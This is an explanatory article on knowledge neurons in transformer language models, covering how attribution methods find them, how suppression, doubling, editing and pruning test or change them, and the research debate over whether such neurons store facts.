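# Editing and pruning knowledge neurons to make language models more robust

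## What knowledge neurons are and what changing them is meant to achieve

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all are transformers, which contain tens of thousands to millions of small computing units called neurons. Some neurons have far more effect than others on whether the model produces a particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) named these "knowledge neurons" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Researchers have since altered or deleted such neurons to correct facts, remove unwanted behaviour and make models more dependable on unfamiliar input. They still disagree about whether a knowledge neuron stores a fact or only affects whether the model produces it.

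### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in this version, and each block has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions in the text. In "The capital of Ireland is", the vector at "is" contains nothing about Ireland until attention brings in information from the earlier words. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

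Both parts work by addition. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the one that came in, so that at any depth the running vector equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, point to this additive structure as the reason one can split a model's computation into separate contributions. After the last block, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the word. (BERT fills in a blank where most current models continue a text, but the layers work in the same way.)

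*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that a model's internal features form during training because they help it to predict. Nobody programs facts into the model, so anyone who wants to change one fact has to search for the weights that matter to it.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Write *x* for the running vector as it enters an MLP layer with *m* neurons. In the original design, the layer has two matrices, *K* and *V*, each with one row per neuron. Leaving out some constant terms, the layer's output is

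$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the input resembles the neuron's row in *K*. The function *f* then damps or removes negative values; ReLU, a common choice, sets them to zero. The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the input. The vector $v_i$, the neuron's row in *V*, is the same for every input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls it the value vector. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of a fixed vector to the running vector.

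Most current models use a gated layer instead, a design that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) put forward in several versions. The version in widest use is SwiGLU, found in the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 models. It has three matrices, known as gate, up and down. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the parts of the gate and up matrices that belong to neuron *i*, then

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

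and the value vector $v_i$ is now a row of the down matrix. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, write the output of this layer as the same weighted sum, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. What the gate changes is how the activation comes about, and one practical consequence is that activations can be strongly negative. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its value vector, so setting it to zero pushes the output towards whatever the value vector favours.

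Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also worked out how a single neuron changes a word's probability. The neuron multiplies the word's score by $\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the stored vector for word *w*. The model then rescales all the scores to add up to one.

Suppose a model uses vectors of only two numbers and can output only two words, "Dublin" with the vector (1, 0) and "Cork" with the vector (0, 1). The prompt is "The capital of Ireland is", and after the earlier layers the two words have equal scores. The last MLP layer has three neurons, which together add (3.5, 1.5) to the running vector. "Dublin" then scores 2 higher than "Cork", which gives it a probability of 88%.

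| Neuron | Activation | Value vector | Vector added | Probability of "Dublin" with this neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin neuron | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 27% |
| Cork neuron | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 95% |
| Neutral neuron | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 88% |

Zeroing the Dublin neuron makes the model give the wrong answer. Zeroing the Cork neuron makes the right answer more likely. Zeroing the neutral neuron doesn't change which answer the model chooses, because that neuron raised the scores of both words equally.

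The prompt might instead be "The second-largest city in the Republic of Ireland is". If the three activations stay the same because the neurons respond to little more than the word "Ireland", the model again answers "Dublin" with 88% probability, which is now wrong. Zeroing the Dublin neuron raises the probability of "Cork" from 12% to 73%. The case for pruning influential neurons rests on situations like this, where a strong tendency towards the wrong answer overrides a weaker, better-founded one. The main worry about the method is that the same deletion makes the model answer the question about the capital incorrectly.

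In a real model, the zeroed neuron is usually followed by other layers. Their outputs also change because they take the altered vector as input, so the final effect is rarely just the subtraction of the neuron's own contribution.

### From key-value memories to knowledge neurons

The sum has the form of a lookup. Each row of *K* acts as a key, and the layer returns a blend of the values whose keys match the input best. Others had noticed this resemblance to a lookup, but Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what the memories stored. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

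The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and another to passages about television shows. In the lower layers, the pattern was usually a shared last word, while shared topics became more common in the upper layers.

The evidence about the values is weaker. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of words and checked whether its top word was the one that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority of neurons. Each layer also combined the outputs of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The lookup description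 fits the arithmetic well, but it gives no reason to expect each fact to be stored in a single neuron.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless moved from patterns to facts, hypothesizing that MLP layers store facts and that a few neurons express each one. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a sentence with a blank for BERT to fill. They then gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the correct answer, and kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. This left an average of about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model.

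Later authors have used the term more broadly. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) apply it to neurons that hold "task-related information" as well as facts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to find neurons tied to a model's knowledge about social bias, then strengthens those neurons to reduce biased answers.

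Researchers disagree about whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLP layers hold patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found that the supposed knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, were largely the same from fact to fact, and concluded that they route signals arriving from elsewhere. By contrast, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the many studies that locate and edit facts as strong evidence that MLP layers are a place where models store them. One neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts, which Barez and colleagues give as a reason why many researchers have moved from single neurons to other units. The safest definition of a knowledge neuron is one whose activation strongly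 affects whether the model states a particular fact, because experimenters can test this without settling whether the neuron stores the fact.

### Suppressing, amplifying, editing and pruning

Suppressing a neuron means setting its activation to zero while the model runs. The weights don't change, so the neuron can be restored on the next run, which makes suppression a convenient way to test what a neuron does. Amplifying a neuron means raising its activation, which Dai and colleagues did by doubling it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used amplification to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, increasing the weight of only ten value vectors.

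Editing changes the weights so that the model gives an answer the editor has chosen. In the miniature model, replacing the Dublin neuron's value vector (2, 0) with (0, 2) makes the model name "Cork" as the capital of Ireland with 98% probability. Pruning permanently sets a neuron's weights to zero. Zeroing the value vector is enough to remove the neuron's effect, and Dai and colleagues did this to twenty neurons at a time to erase a whole type of fact, such as people's places of birth. In a gated layer without constant terms, zeroing the neuron's part of the gate or up matrix has the same result, because either change makes the activation zero.

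Pruning a neuron and suppressing it give the same output on any single input. But a pruned neuron is missing for every later input, including those the experimenter never tested, and any copy of the pruned model will lack it too.

In most engineering work, pruning is meant to make a model smaller or faster, so engineers remove whatever matters least and try to keep the output the same. In an idealised test, Liu and colleagues skipped the 70% of neurons with the smallest activations for each input. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. They chose the neurons afresh for each input and deleted nothing, so the result does not mean that 70% of a model could be removed permanently. Someone who prunes knowledge neurons instead picks the most influential ones in order to change the output, and must then show that it changed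 for the better and that nothing else broke.

### The claim, and four things it can mean

Ali and colleagues write that identifying knowledge neurons opened the way to controlled editing and selective pruning "to enhance model robustness and generalization". Their own argument is about shortcuts that a model may learn, such as associating a certain keyword with a certain answer choice. The shortcut works until the model meets questions where the link no longer holds. If a few neurons encode the shortcut, pruning them should force the model to rely on sounder reasoning.

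This assumes that the sounder reasoning already exists elsewhere in the network. It may well, since Barez and colleagues note that transformers usually have more capacity than they need and can hold the same information in many places. But redundancy that lets a good mechanism survive the loss of a few neurons can also preserve a bad one, or a fact that somebody wanted removed.

"Robustness" and "generalisation" also cover at least four different achievements. For example, someone might use ten sample reviews to prune a model that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

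The most modest goal is higher accuracy on new examples of the same task, such as more reviews from the same collection. Ali and colleagues tested this by using ten examples from a benchmark's training portion to choose which neurons to prune, then measuring accuracy on its test portion. They reported gains of 0.7 to 7.6 percentage points for one Llama 2 model. They also discuss novel tasks and distributions, but this test cannot show whether the gains extend to them.

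A model pruned on film reviews transfers to other data if it also does better, or at least no worse, on restaurant reviews or a different task. Gains on the film reviews do not guarantee this, because a pruning procedure with only ten examples could remove one shortcut and leave the model relying on another that happens to work on the same collection.

A model is steady under altered or hostile inputs if its verdict on a review stays the same when the review is reworded, misspelled, or given a sentence planted to flip the verdict. For a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, the hostile input is a prompt written to get around the refusal. This kind of steadiness needs separate tests because it can get worse even as average accuracy on ordinary examples rises.

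Whether a removal lasts is a property of the change more than of the model's skill. Suppose someone prunes a model so that it can no longer produce a private address or instructions for making a poison. The removal lasts if the ability stays away when a user rephrases the request or a developer trains the model further. Barez and colleagues say that pruning concept-related neurons is often brittle because it can suppress a concept's expression without eliminating the concept, and the model may later relearn what it seemed to have lost.

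## How the neurons are found

Dai and colleagues first score all of BERT's 36,864 neurons, then filter the results down to a short list for each fact.

### Scoring a neuron

The search begins with a cloze prompt, a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Dai and colleagues look only at the probability BERT gives to the correct word, "Dublin", and only at the neurons' activations at the gap, where the model makes its prediction.

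Suppose a neuron has activation $\bar{a}$ on this prompt. An experimenter can overwrite that activation with another number *z*, let the rest of the model run as usual, and read off the new probability of "Dublin". Call this probability $P(z)$. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{a})\,d\alpha$$

Here α works like a dial that turns the neuron up from 0 (off) to 1 (its actual activation). $P'$ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. The technique is called integrated gradients because it adds up the gradient over the whole turn of the dial. A computer can't evaluate infinitely many settings, so Dai and colleagues use 20 evenly spaced ones:

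$$\text{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{a}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar{a}\right)$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1, and setting it to α gives the right answer a probability of $0.1 + 0.5\alpha^2$. That probability is 10% with the neuron off and 60% with it fully on. The gradient at α is α, so the sum is the average of 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1, which is 0.525. The exact integral is 0.5. The sum is slightly high because it uses the gradient at the upper end of each step, where this curve is steepest.

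The exact score of 0.5 is also the difference between 60% and 10%, and this holds for any curve. By the chain rule, $\bar{a}P'(\alpha\bar{a})$ is the rate at which the probability changes as the dial turns. Adding up a rate of change over the whole turn gives the total change:

$$\text{Attr} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}P(\alpha\bar{a})\,d\alpha = P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$$

For a single neuron, the printed formula equals the drop in probability when only that neuron is switched off. Running the model once normally and once with the neuron set to zero gives the same number without gradients. In the previous section's miniature model, the Dublin neuron scores 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61, the Cork neuron scores −0.07, and the neutral neuron scores zero.

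The gradient at the actual activation would be a poor substitute in these examples. Multiplying it by the activation gives 1.0 for the neuron whose true effect is 0.5. For the Dublin neuron it gives 0.32, about half the true effect, because the probability has already begun to level off toward 100%.

### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer

Computing 20 gradients makes sense if the program increases the activations of a whole layer at once, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in the layer. For a single neuron, the 20 gradients seem unnecessary if two runs of the model give the same answer as the integral.

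Dai and colleagues almost certainly computed their published scores by scaling one whole layer at a time, although their formula describes scaling a single neuron. They report a running time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each of BERT's neurons separately, in 20 steps per prompt, would take about 6.6 million passes, or half a million per second, far more than their graphics cards could handle. Scaling the twelve layers one after another takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 passes, or about 160 per second, which is feasible.

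With this change, the scores in a layer add up to the drop in probability when the whole layer is switched off, and each neuron's score is its share of that drop.

Suppose a fact depends on two neurons in the same layer, with dials *a* and *b*, and the probability of the right answer is $0.1 + 0.5ab$. Switching off either neuron lowers that probability by 0.5, so the printed formula gives each a score of 0.5. If the program turns both up together, the probability follows the curve from the earlier example, and each neuron scores 0.25, half of the total rise of 0.5.

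Now suppose either neuron is enough by itself, and the probability is $0.1 + 0.5(a + b - ab)$. Switching off one neuron changes nothing, so the printed formula gives each a score of zero, even though switching off both would lower the probability by 0.5. Scaling the layer again gives each neuron a score of 0.25.

Scaling a layer is therefore better at finding neurons that back each other up, at least within that layer, but worse at predicting the effect of pruning one of them. A high score from this method still needs to be checked by removing the neuron.

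### From scores to a short list

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. In the miniature model, the cut-off would be 0.12, and only the Dublin neuron would pass. Because the cut-off is a fraction of the top score, at least one neuron passes whenever any score is positive, even on a prompt where no neuron has much effect.

Some of the neurons that pass may respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one particular sentence. To remove them, the researchers tested each fact in several wordings, using PARAREL, a dataset of sentence templates written by experts. The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. They first kept a neuron only if it passed the cut-off on more than 70% of a fact's wordings, or at least seven for a fact with nine. They then raised or lowered this percentage in steps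 of five percentage points, separately for each relation, until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

Because of this last step, the number of knowledge neurons found per fact depends partly on the method's settings, so an average of about four is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

The filter can also pass neurons that aren't specific to the fact, because all the wordings share the same subject, relation and answer. Such a neuron might respond to capitals in general, or favour "Dublin" whenever Ireland comes up. Prompts that state a different fact in the same way, such as "The capital of France is ___", would reveal the first kind. An open-source replication called *knowledge neurons* lists such negative examples among its planned improvements. Prompts that have the same answer but are about a different fact would reveal the second kind. The replication's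 sample code includes two of these among its seven prompts for "Paris is the capital of France", one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about France's most populous city. However, the code counts them as rewordings, which favours neurons tied to the word "Paris" over neurons tied to the fact about the capital.

### What the search found in BERT

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues repeated the same search but scored each neuron by its raw activation.

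| Average number of neurons | Attribution score | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Nearly half of the neurons chosen by activation were also chosen for a fact with a completely different relation. These neurons respond strongly to almost any text. The neurons chosen by attribution were far more specific, and suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer much more.

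Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons. Pruning all the neurons for one capital is therefore likely to disturb facts about other capitals.

Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers. The fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had two neurons, 2141 in layer 9 and 1122 in layer 10. The fact that Kuwait is in Asia had four, in layers 6, 9 and 10.

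Neurons left off a short list like this can also affect the answer. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured how changes in activation affect the probability of the right answer in seven models, including BERT. As they added up the neurons' estimated influence, the total kept rising until they had included every neuron, so no small group accounted for nearly all of it. Roughly half of the neurons they sampled lowered the probability of the right answer when turned up.

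Dai and colleagues' cut-off discards all such neurons because their scores are negative. This works for finding neurons that support a fact. Finding neurons that cause mistakes requires looking at the negative scores too, or scoring the neurons on a different output, as Ali and colleagues do with the model's own top answer.

The search can also be applied to linguistic tasks. A University of Toronto page on the work of Niu and colleagues reports that the neurons found for these tasks are localised in much the same way as those for facts. The procedure detects a neuron's influence on a chosen word, whatever the reason for it.

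### Current models and longer answers

Most current language models are decoders, which can only continue a text, so the prompt has to end just before the answer. This rules out many of PARAREL's templates, and the replication's to-do list includes finding a better dataset for GPT-like models. When an answer has several tokens, the replication computes integrated gradients for each token and averages the results, which takes a lot of computation when the answer is a sentence or a paragraph.

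In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) turn each question into a multiple-choice one and tell the model to reply with only a letter. They then need the probability of just one token, however long the right answer is. They draw the wrong options from other answers in the same subject area. They also put each question into three prompt templates and shuffle the options, so that a neuron doesn't score well just because it favours a particular letter.

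In the gated layers of current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number. Chen and colleagues increase the second number and leave the gate alone, and they report better results than when they increase the gate. By the formula, the two choices should give identical scores, because the output depends only on the product. The scores could differ if they tested the gate by scaling the input to its SiLU function instead of the output, but they don't say whether they did.

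They then add up each neuron's scores over the three templates and divide by the total for all neurons, so that scores from different questions are comparable. The next step lowers the ranking of neurons that turn up everywhere. For each question, the neurons above the 0.2 cut-off form a cluster. If there are *N* clusters and a neuron appears in *n* of them, its score is multiplied by

$$\log\frac{N}{n+1}$$

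Search engines use a similar method to give less weight to words that occur in most documents. One of the test sets has 552 questions from high-school exams in six subjects. With natural logarithms, a neuron that appears for only one of these questions has its score multiplied by 5.6. The multiplier is 1.7 for a neuron that appears for 100 questions and almost zero for one that appears for all 552.

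Finally, the researchers take the 20 neurons with the highest scores and remove any that appear in more than 30% of the clusters. They found that these "common neurons" promote option letters, punctuation, names of months, and words such as "and" and "to". The remaining neurons are the "query-relevant neurons". In Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 neurons, this left about 13 per exam question, and about 15 per question in a second test set that covered six languages. Many were in layers 15 to 18 of the model's 32 and others were around layer 30, whereas the neurons Dai and colleagues found in BERT were concentrated in the very top layers.

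Chen and colleagues tested whether the neurons were specific to a question by doubling the neurons' activations and comparing the effect on that question with the effect on unrelated questions. A higher ratio of the first effect to the second means the neurons are more specific.

| Neurons chosen by | Ratio, exam subjects | Ratio, languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 6.7 |
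| Query-relevant method, common neurons left in | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Full query-relevant method | 4.4 | 41.2 |

Most of the gain on the language questions came from removing the common neurons. The ratio of 41.2 is less dramatic than it looks, because a ratio can become very large when the effect on unrelated questions is close to zero. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong is a plainer measure. Suppressing the query-relevant neurons switched 18.2% of answers on the exam questions and 24.8% on the language questions, compared with 3.8% and 16.0% for the adapted method of Dai and colleagues. This is a clear improvement, but about three quarters or more of the answers did not switch.

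The multiple-choice format also means that the search targets neurons that help the model recognise a correct explanation among four options, rather than write one. Chen and colleagues' tests do not show that the same neurons matter for both tasks.

### Choosing a scoring method

Researchers have several other ways to score neurons, and some take far longer to run than others. The timings below come from Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B.

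| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | How strongly the neuron responds | One forward pass | Ignores which answer the neuron favours |
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in activation | 0.15 seconds | Can mislead about complete removal |
| Integrated gradients | The neuron's share of a layer's effect | 19.3 seconds | Slow, and the share can differ from the effect of removal |
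| Direct removal | Fall in probability with the neuron off | 352,256 forward passes | Very slow, and misses backups |
| Contrast between two datasets | Difference in any of these scores | One score per text | Picks up every difference between the datasets |

Raw activation is the score that takes the least compute, and it is the least informative. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou compared eight quick scoring methods by zeroing the ten neurons each ranked highest, and found activation alone of little use. A large activation may multiply a value vector that favours some other word.

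Their own method did best. It measures how much a neuron's contribution to the running vector raises the log probability of the right answer, converting the vector into word probabilities as though the model ended there. Zeroing the top ten neurons in Llama-7B lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. Zhao and colleagues timed the method at 6.1 seconds.

The method measures only what a neuron adds directly, so it misses neurons that work by activating others in later layers. Yu and Ananiadou needed a separate procedure to find these. Zeroing 1,000 of them in the earlier layers of Llama-7B cut the probability of the right answer by 95% on average, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Methods that use the gradient of the final output don't have this limitation, because the gradient includes a neuron's effects through all the later layers.

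The plain gradient may be good enough for most purposes. Zhao and colleagues shifted activations in small steps and measured the probability of the right answer. For about 97% of randomly sampled neurons in Llama-2-7B, and 94% of those with the largest gradients, the probability changed almost linearly as long as the shift stayed within two units. When the response is linear, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of larger changes, so integrating it adds nothing.

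They also checked how well each method's scores matched the measured effects. Across the models, the size of the gradient matched with an average correlation of 0.96, but the sign was often reversed. Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation largely fixed this, which suggests that their shifts moved activations away from zero instead of always upwards. On Llama-2-7B, the corrected gradient reached a correlation of 0.81, against 0.54 for integrated gradients, and was 120 times faster. The comparison is a little unfair to integrated gradients, which estimate the effect of moving an activation all the way to zero rather than shifting it slightly.

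The most reliable way to find out what pruning a single neuron will do is to remove it and see what changes. But testing every neuron in Llama-2-7B this way would take more than 14 hours for a single prompt, even if each run took only the 0.15 seconds needed to compute a gradient. A sensible compromise is to rank all the neurons by gradient, then remove only the top few hundred, one at a time, to see which ones matter.

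Methods that intervene on the model can still give different answers for different wordings of the same fact. One such method, causal tracing, changes the model's internal vectors to find the layer that matters most for a fact. When Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT2-XL in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. They tested only a few prompts, but the result is a good reason to use many wordings with any of these methods.

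Contrasting two datasets suits targets that have no single right answer to score, such as a habit of writing insults. A researcher collects texts that show the habit and texts that don't, scores every neuron on both, and selects the neurons whose scores differ most. This takes modest compute because a score that is quick to calculate is usually enough. The hard part is collecting texts that differ only in the habit. If the insulting texts are also shorter, or mostly about politics, the search will also find neurons for short texts or politics, and pruning those would damage unrelated abilities.

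## Checking that the neurons matter for the fact

The search described above returns a short list of neurons for almost any fact, even when no neuron has much influence on it. Anyone who plans to change a model's weights therefore needs separate evidence that the listed neurons matter, and that they matter more for this fact than for others.

### Switching the neurons off and doubling them

For each fact, Dai and colleagues first set the activations of its knowledge neurons to zero and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. They then doubled the original activations and measured again. For comparison, they repeated both tests with neurons chosen by raw activation.

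| Neurons chosen by | Change in probability, activations at zero | Change in probability, activations doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Raw activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, averaged over many facts. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a typical fall would lower it to about 43%, and a typical rise would raise it to about 79%.

The comparison shows that switching off just any few highly active neurons doesn't spoil the answer. Otherwise the test is weaker than it looks. Its facts and sentence templates came from the same collection as those used in the search, and the neurons were chosen for their estimated effect, so finding an effect mainly confirms that the estimate works. The doubling result adds little because most neurons have a nearly linear effect on the answer, as Zhao and colleagues later found. This means that doubling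 an activation raises the answer's probability about as much as zeroing the activation lowers it.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text they hadn't used to find them. For each of their 27,738 facts, they used the Bing search engine to collect up to ten texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and up to ten chosen only for mentioning the subject. This gave them more than 476,000 texts. They blanked out one word in each and recorded the average activation of the fact's neurons.

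| Text | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions subject and answer, with the answer blanked out | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Chosen for the subject only, with a random word blanked out | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by attribution were active on texts likely to state the fact and almost inactive on other texts. This is better evidence than the suppression test because the wordings were new. But the texts differed in both topic and missing word. A "Dublin" neuron might activate whenever the missing word is a city name, whatever the country, but not when it is "the". Testing texts about other countries, with their capitals blanked out, would have shown whether the neurons respond to the fact or to any missing city name.

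The individual examples suggest that the neurons respond to more than the two names. The Dublin neurons had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin the "most iconic destination in all of Ireland". The neurons for Kuwait's continent reached 6.63 on a sentence about the smallest countries in Asia, but only −0.59 on one about a company called Noor Asia. However, the search selected the Dublin neurons using prompts about capitals, so one would expect them to respond less to text that doesn't mention a capital, whatever their role in the network.

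### What a large effect leaves open

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2021, and sceptical readers soon raised objections. One was that most of the knowledge survives when the neurons are suppressed. On average, the right answer keeps about 71% of its original probability after suppression, and it may well remain the model's first choice. For this test, Dai and colleagues reported the change in probability but not how many answers went from right to wrong.

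Another objection was that the neurons may also be used for other things. This is likely because, at 4.13 neurons each, 27,738 facts would need about 115,000 neurons if none were shared, and BERT has 36,864. The average neuron would have to be used for at least three of these facts, besides everything else BERT can do. A result in the published paper also suggests that the neurons have other uses. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the value vectors of a fact's knowledge neurons, perplexity on facts with other relations rose by 7.2, compared with 4.3 when they made the same change to randomly chosen neurons.

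The most serious objection is that suppressing a neuron can show that the model used it on a given prompt, but not that the fact is stored there. A neuron can have a large effect on an answer because it passes on a signal from elsewhere, or because it favours a whole class of words that includes the answer.

The first version illustrated its edits with a few examples, so readers could not tell how often the edits worked or whether editing other neurons would have worked as well. The published version addresses this well by testing ten facts per relation and including a random control, in which the new answer never became BERT's top prediction. Dai and colleagues also toned down their claim that the neurons were "highly correlated" with the expression of knowledge, wording that a summary by the technology news site Synced (2021) attributes to the first version. The published paper says "positively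 correlated" and leaves open whether the neurons store the facts.

### Two neurons for singular and plural

Niu and colleagues ran the same search on a rule of grammar, which few people would call a fact. In English, the determiners "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, while "these" and "those" go with plural ones. BLiMP, a standard collection of grammar tests, has 1,000 pairs of sentences that check this, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The researchers took the 283 different combinations of determiner and noun from these pairs, put each one into all 1,000 sentences, and searched for its knowledge neurons in BERT.

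One neuron, in layer 9, appeared on the short list for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". Neither appeared for the opposite grammatical number.

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on the cut-offs in Dai and colleagues' search. They treated the attribution scores for each prompt as a vector, scaled it to length one, and stacked the vectors for all *n* prompts into a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of that matrix, a number that grows as the vectors line up, the similarity of the prompts is

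$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

This equals 1 when every prompt has the same pattern of scores and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. The results for grammar fell within the range for facts by this measure too.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of "two", "both", "several" and "various", which the search had not used. It made most singular words more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction.

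Yet the model's choices hardly changed. On the test where suppression did most damage, BERT preferred the right determiner in 100% of cases before and 94.8% after. On three related tests the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. The neurons clearly shifted the probabilities, but the rest of the network usually still produced the right word. (Rewriting facts through such neurons can be just as unreliable, with success rates from under 2% to 48% in results that Niu and colleagues cite.)

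The plural neuron also affected words that have no grammatical number. Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues inferred that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear together, which only partly overlaps with the grammatical rule.

Niu and colleagues supported this view with edits, though they used a different method from Dai and colleagues. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes an entire MLP weight matrix so that a chosen prompt gets a new answer. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the model still described Ottawa as the capital in sentences that began with "Ottawa". Another edit made the model recommend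 a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

On larger sets of facts, ROME changed the original answer in at least 96% of cases for GPT-2 XL and in all cases for LLaMA-2 7B. The change carried over to synonyms only 52% to 58% of the time, and to the reversed statement 24% to 34% of the time.

Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. If a system knows that a city is a country's capital, they reason, it should accept the same fact in reverse or with a synonym. The edits show that changing an MLP layer can alter one wording of a fact and miss others, but not that the original model lacked knowledge. The model might store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" in separate places, in which case an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. How much this matters depends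 on what one means by knowledge. Either way, pruning carries the same practical risk. Deleting a neuron may affect other words that appear in similar contexts, and the model may still be able to produce the fact when it is worded differently.

### Neurons that change with the wording

If a few neurons hold a fact, the search should find roughly the same ones however someone phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group from Chen, Dejl and Toni, who developed the multiple-choice search, tested this on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Knowledge Localization*. In one of their examples, the fact that Suleiman I was a Shah, the prompts "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to much the same neurons. In another, the fact that the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor, the same change of verb led to different ones.

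The paper's consistency score for a fact is the number of neurons found for more than one wording of it, divided by the number of different neurons found across all wordings. Suppose the first wording yields neurons A, B and C, the second yields A, D and E, and the third yields F, G and H. Only A appears more than once among the eight different neurons, so the score is 1/8.

With a fixed cut-off on this score, the search method of Dai and colleagues classified 44% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama-2-7B and 84% in Llama-3-8B. Two other search methods gave similar figures. In Llama-3-8B, all three agreed on 77% of facts.

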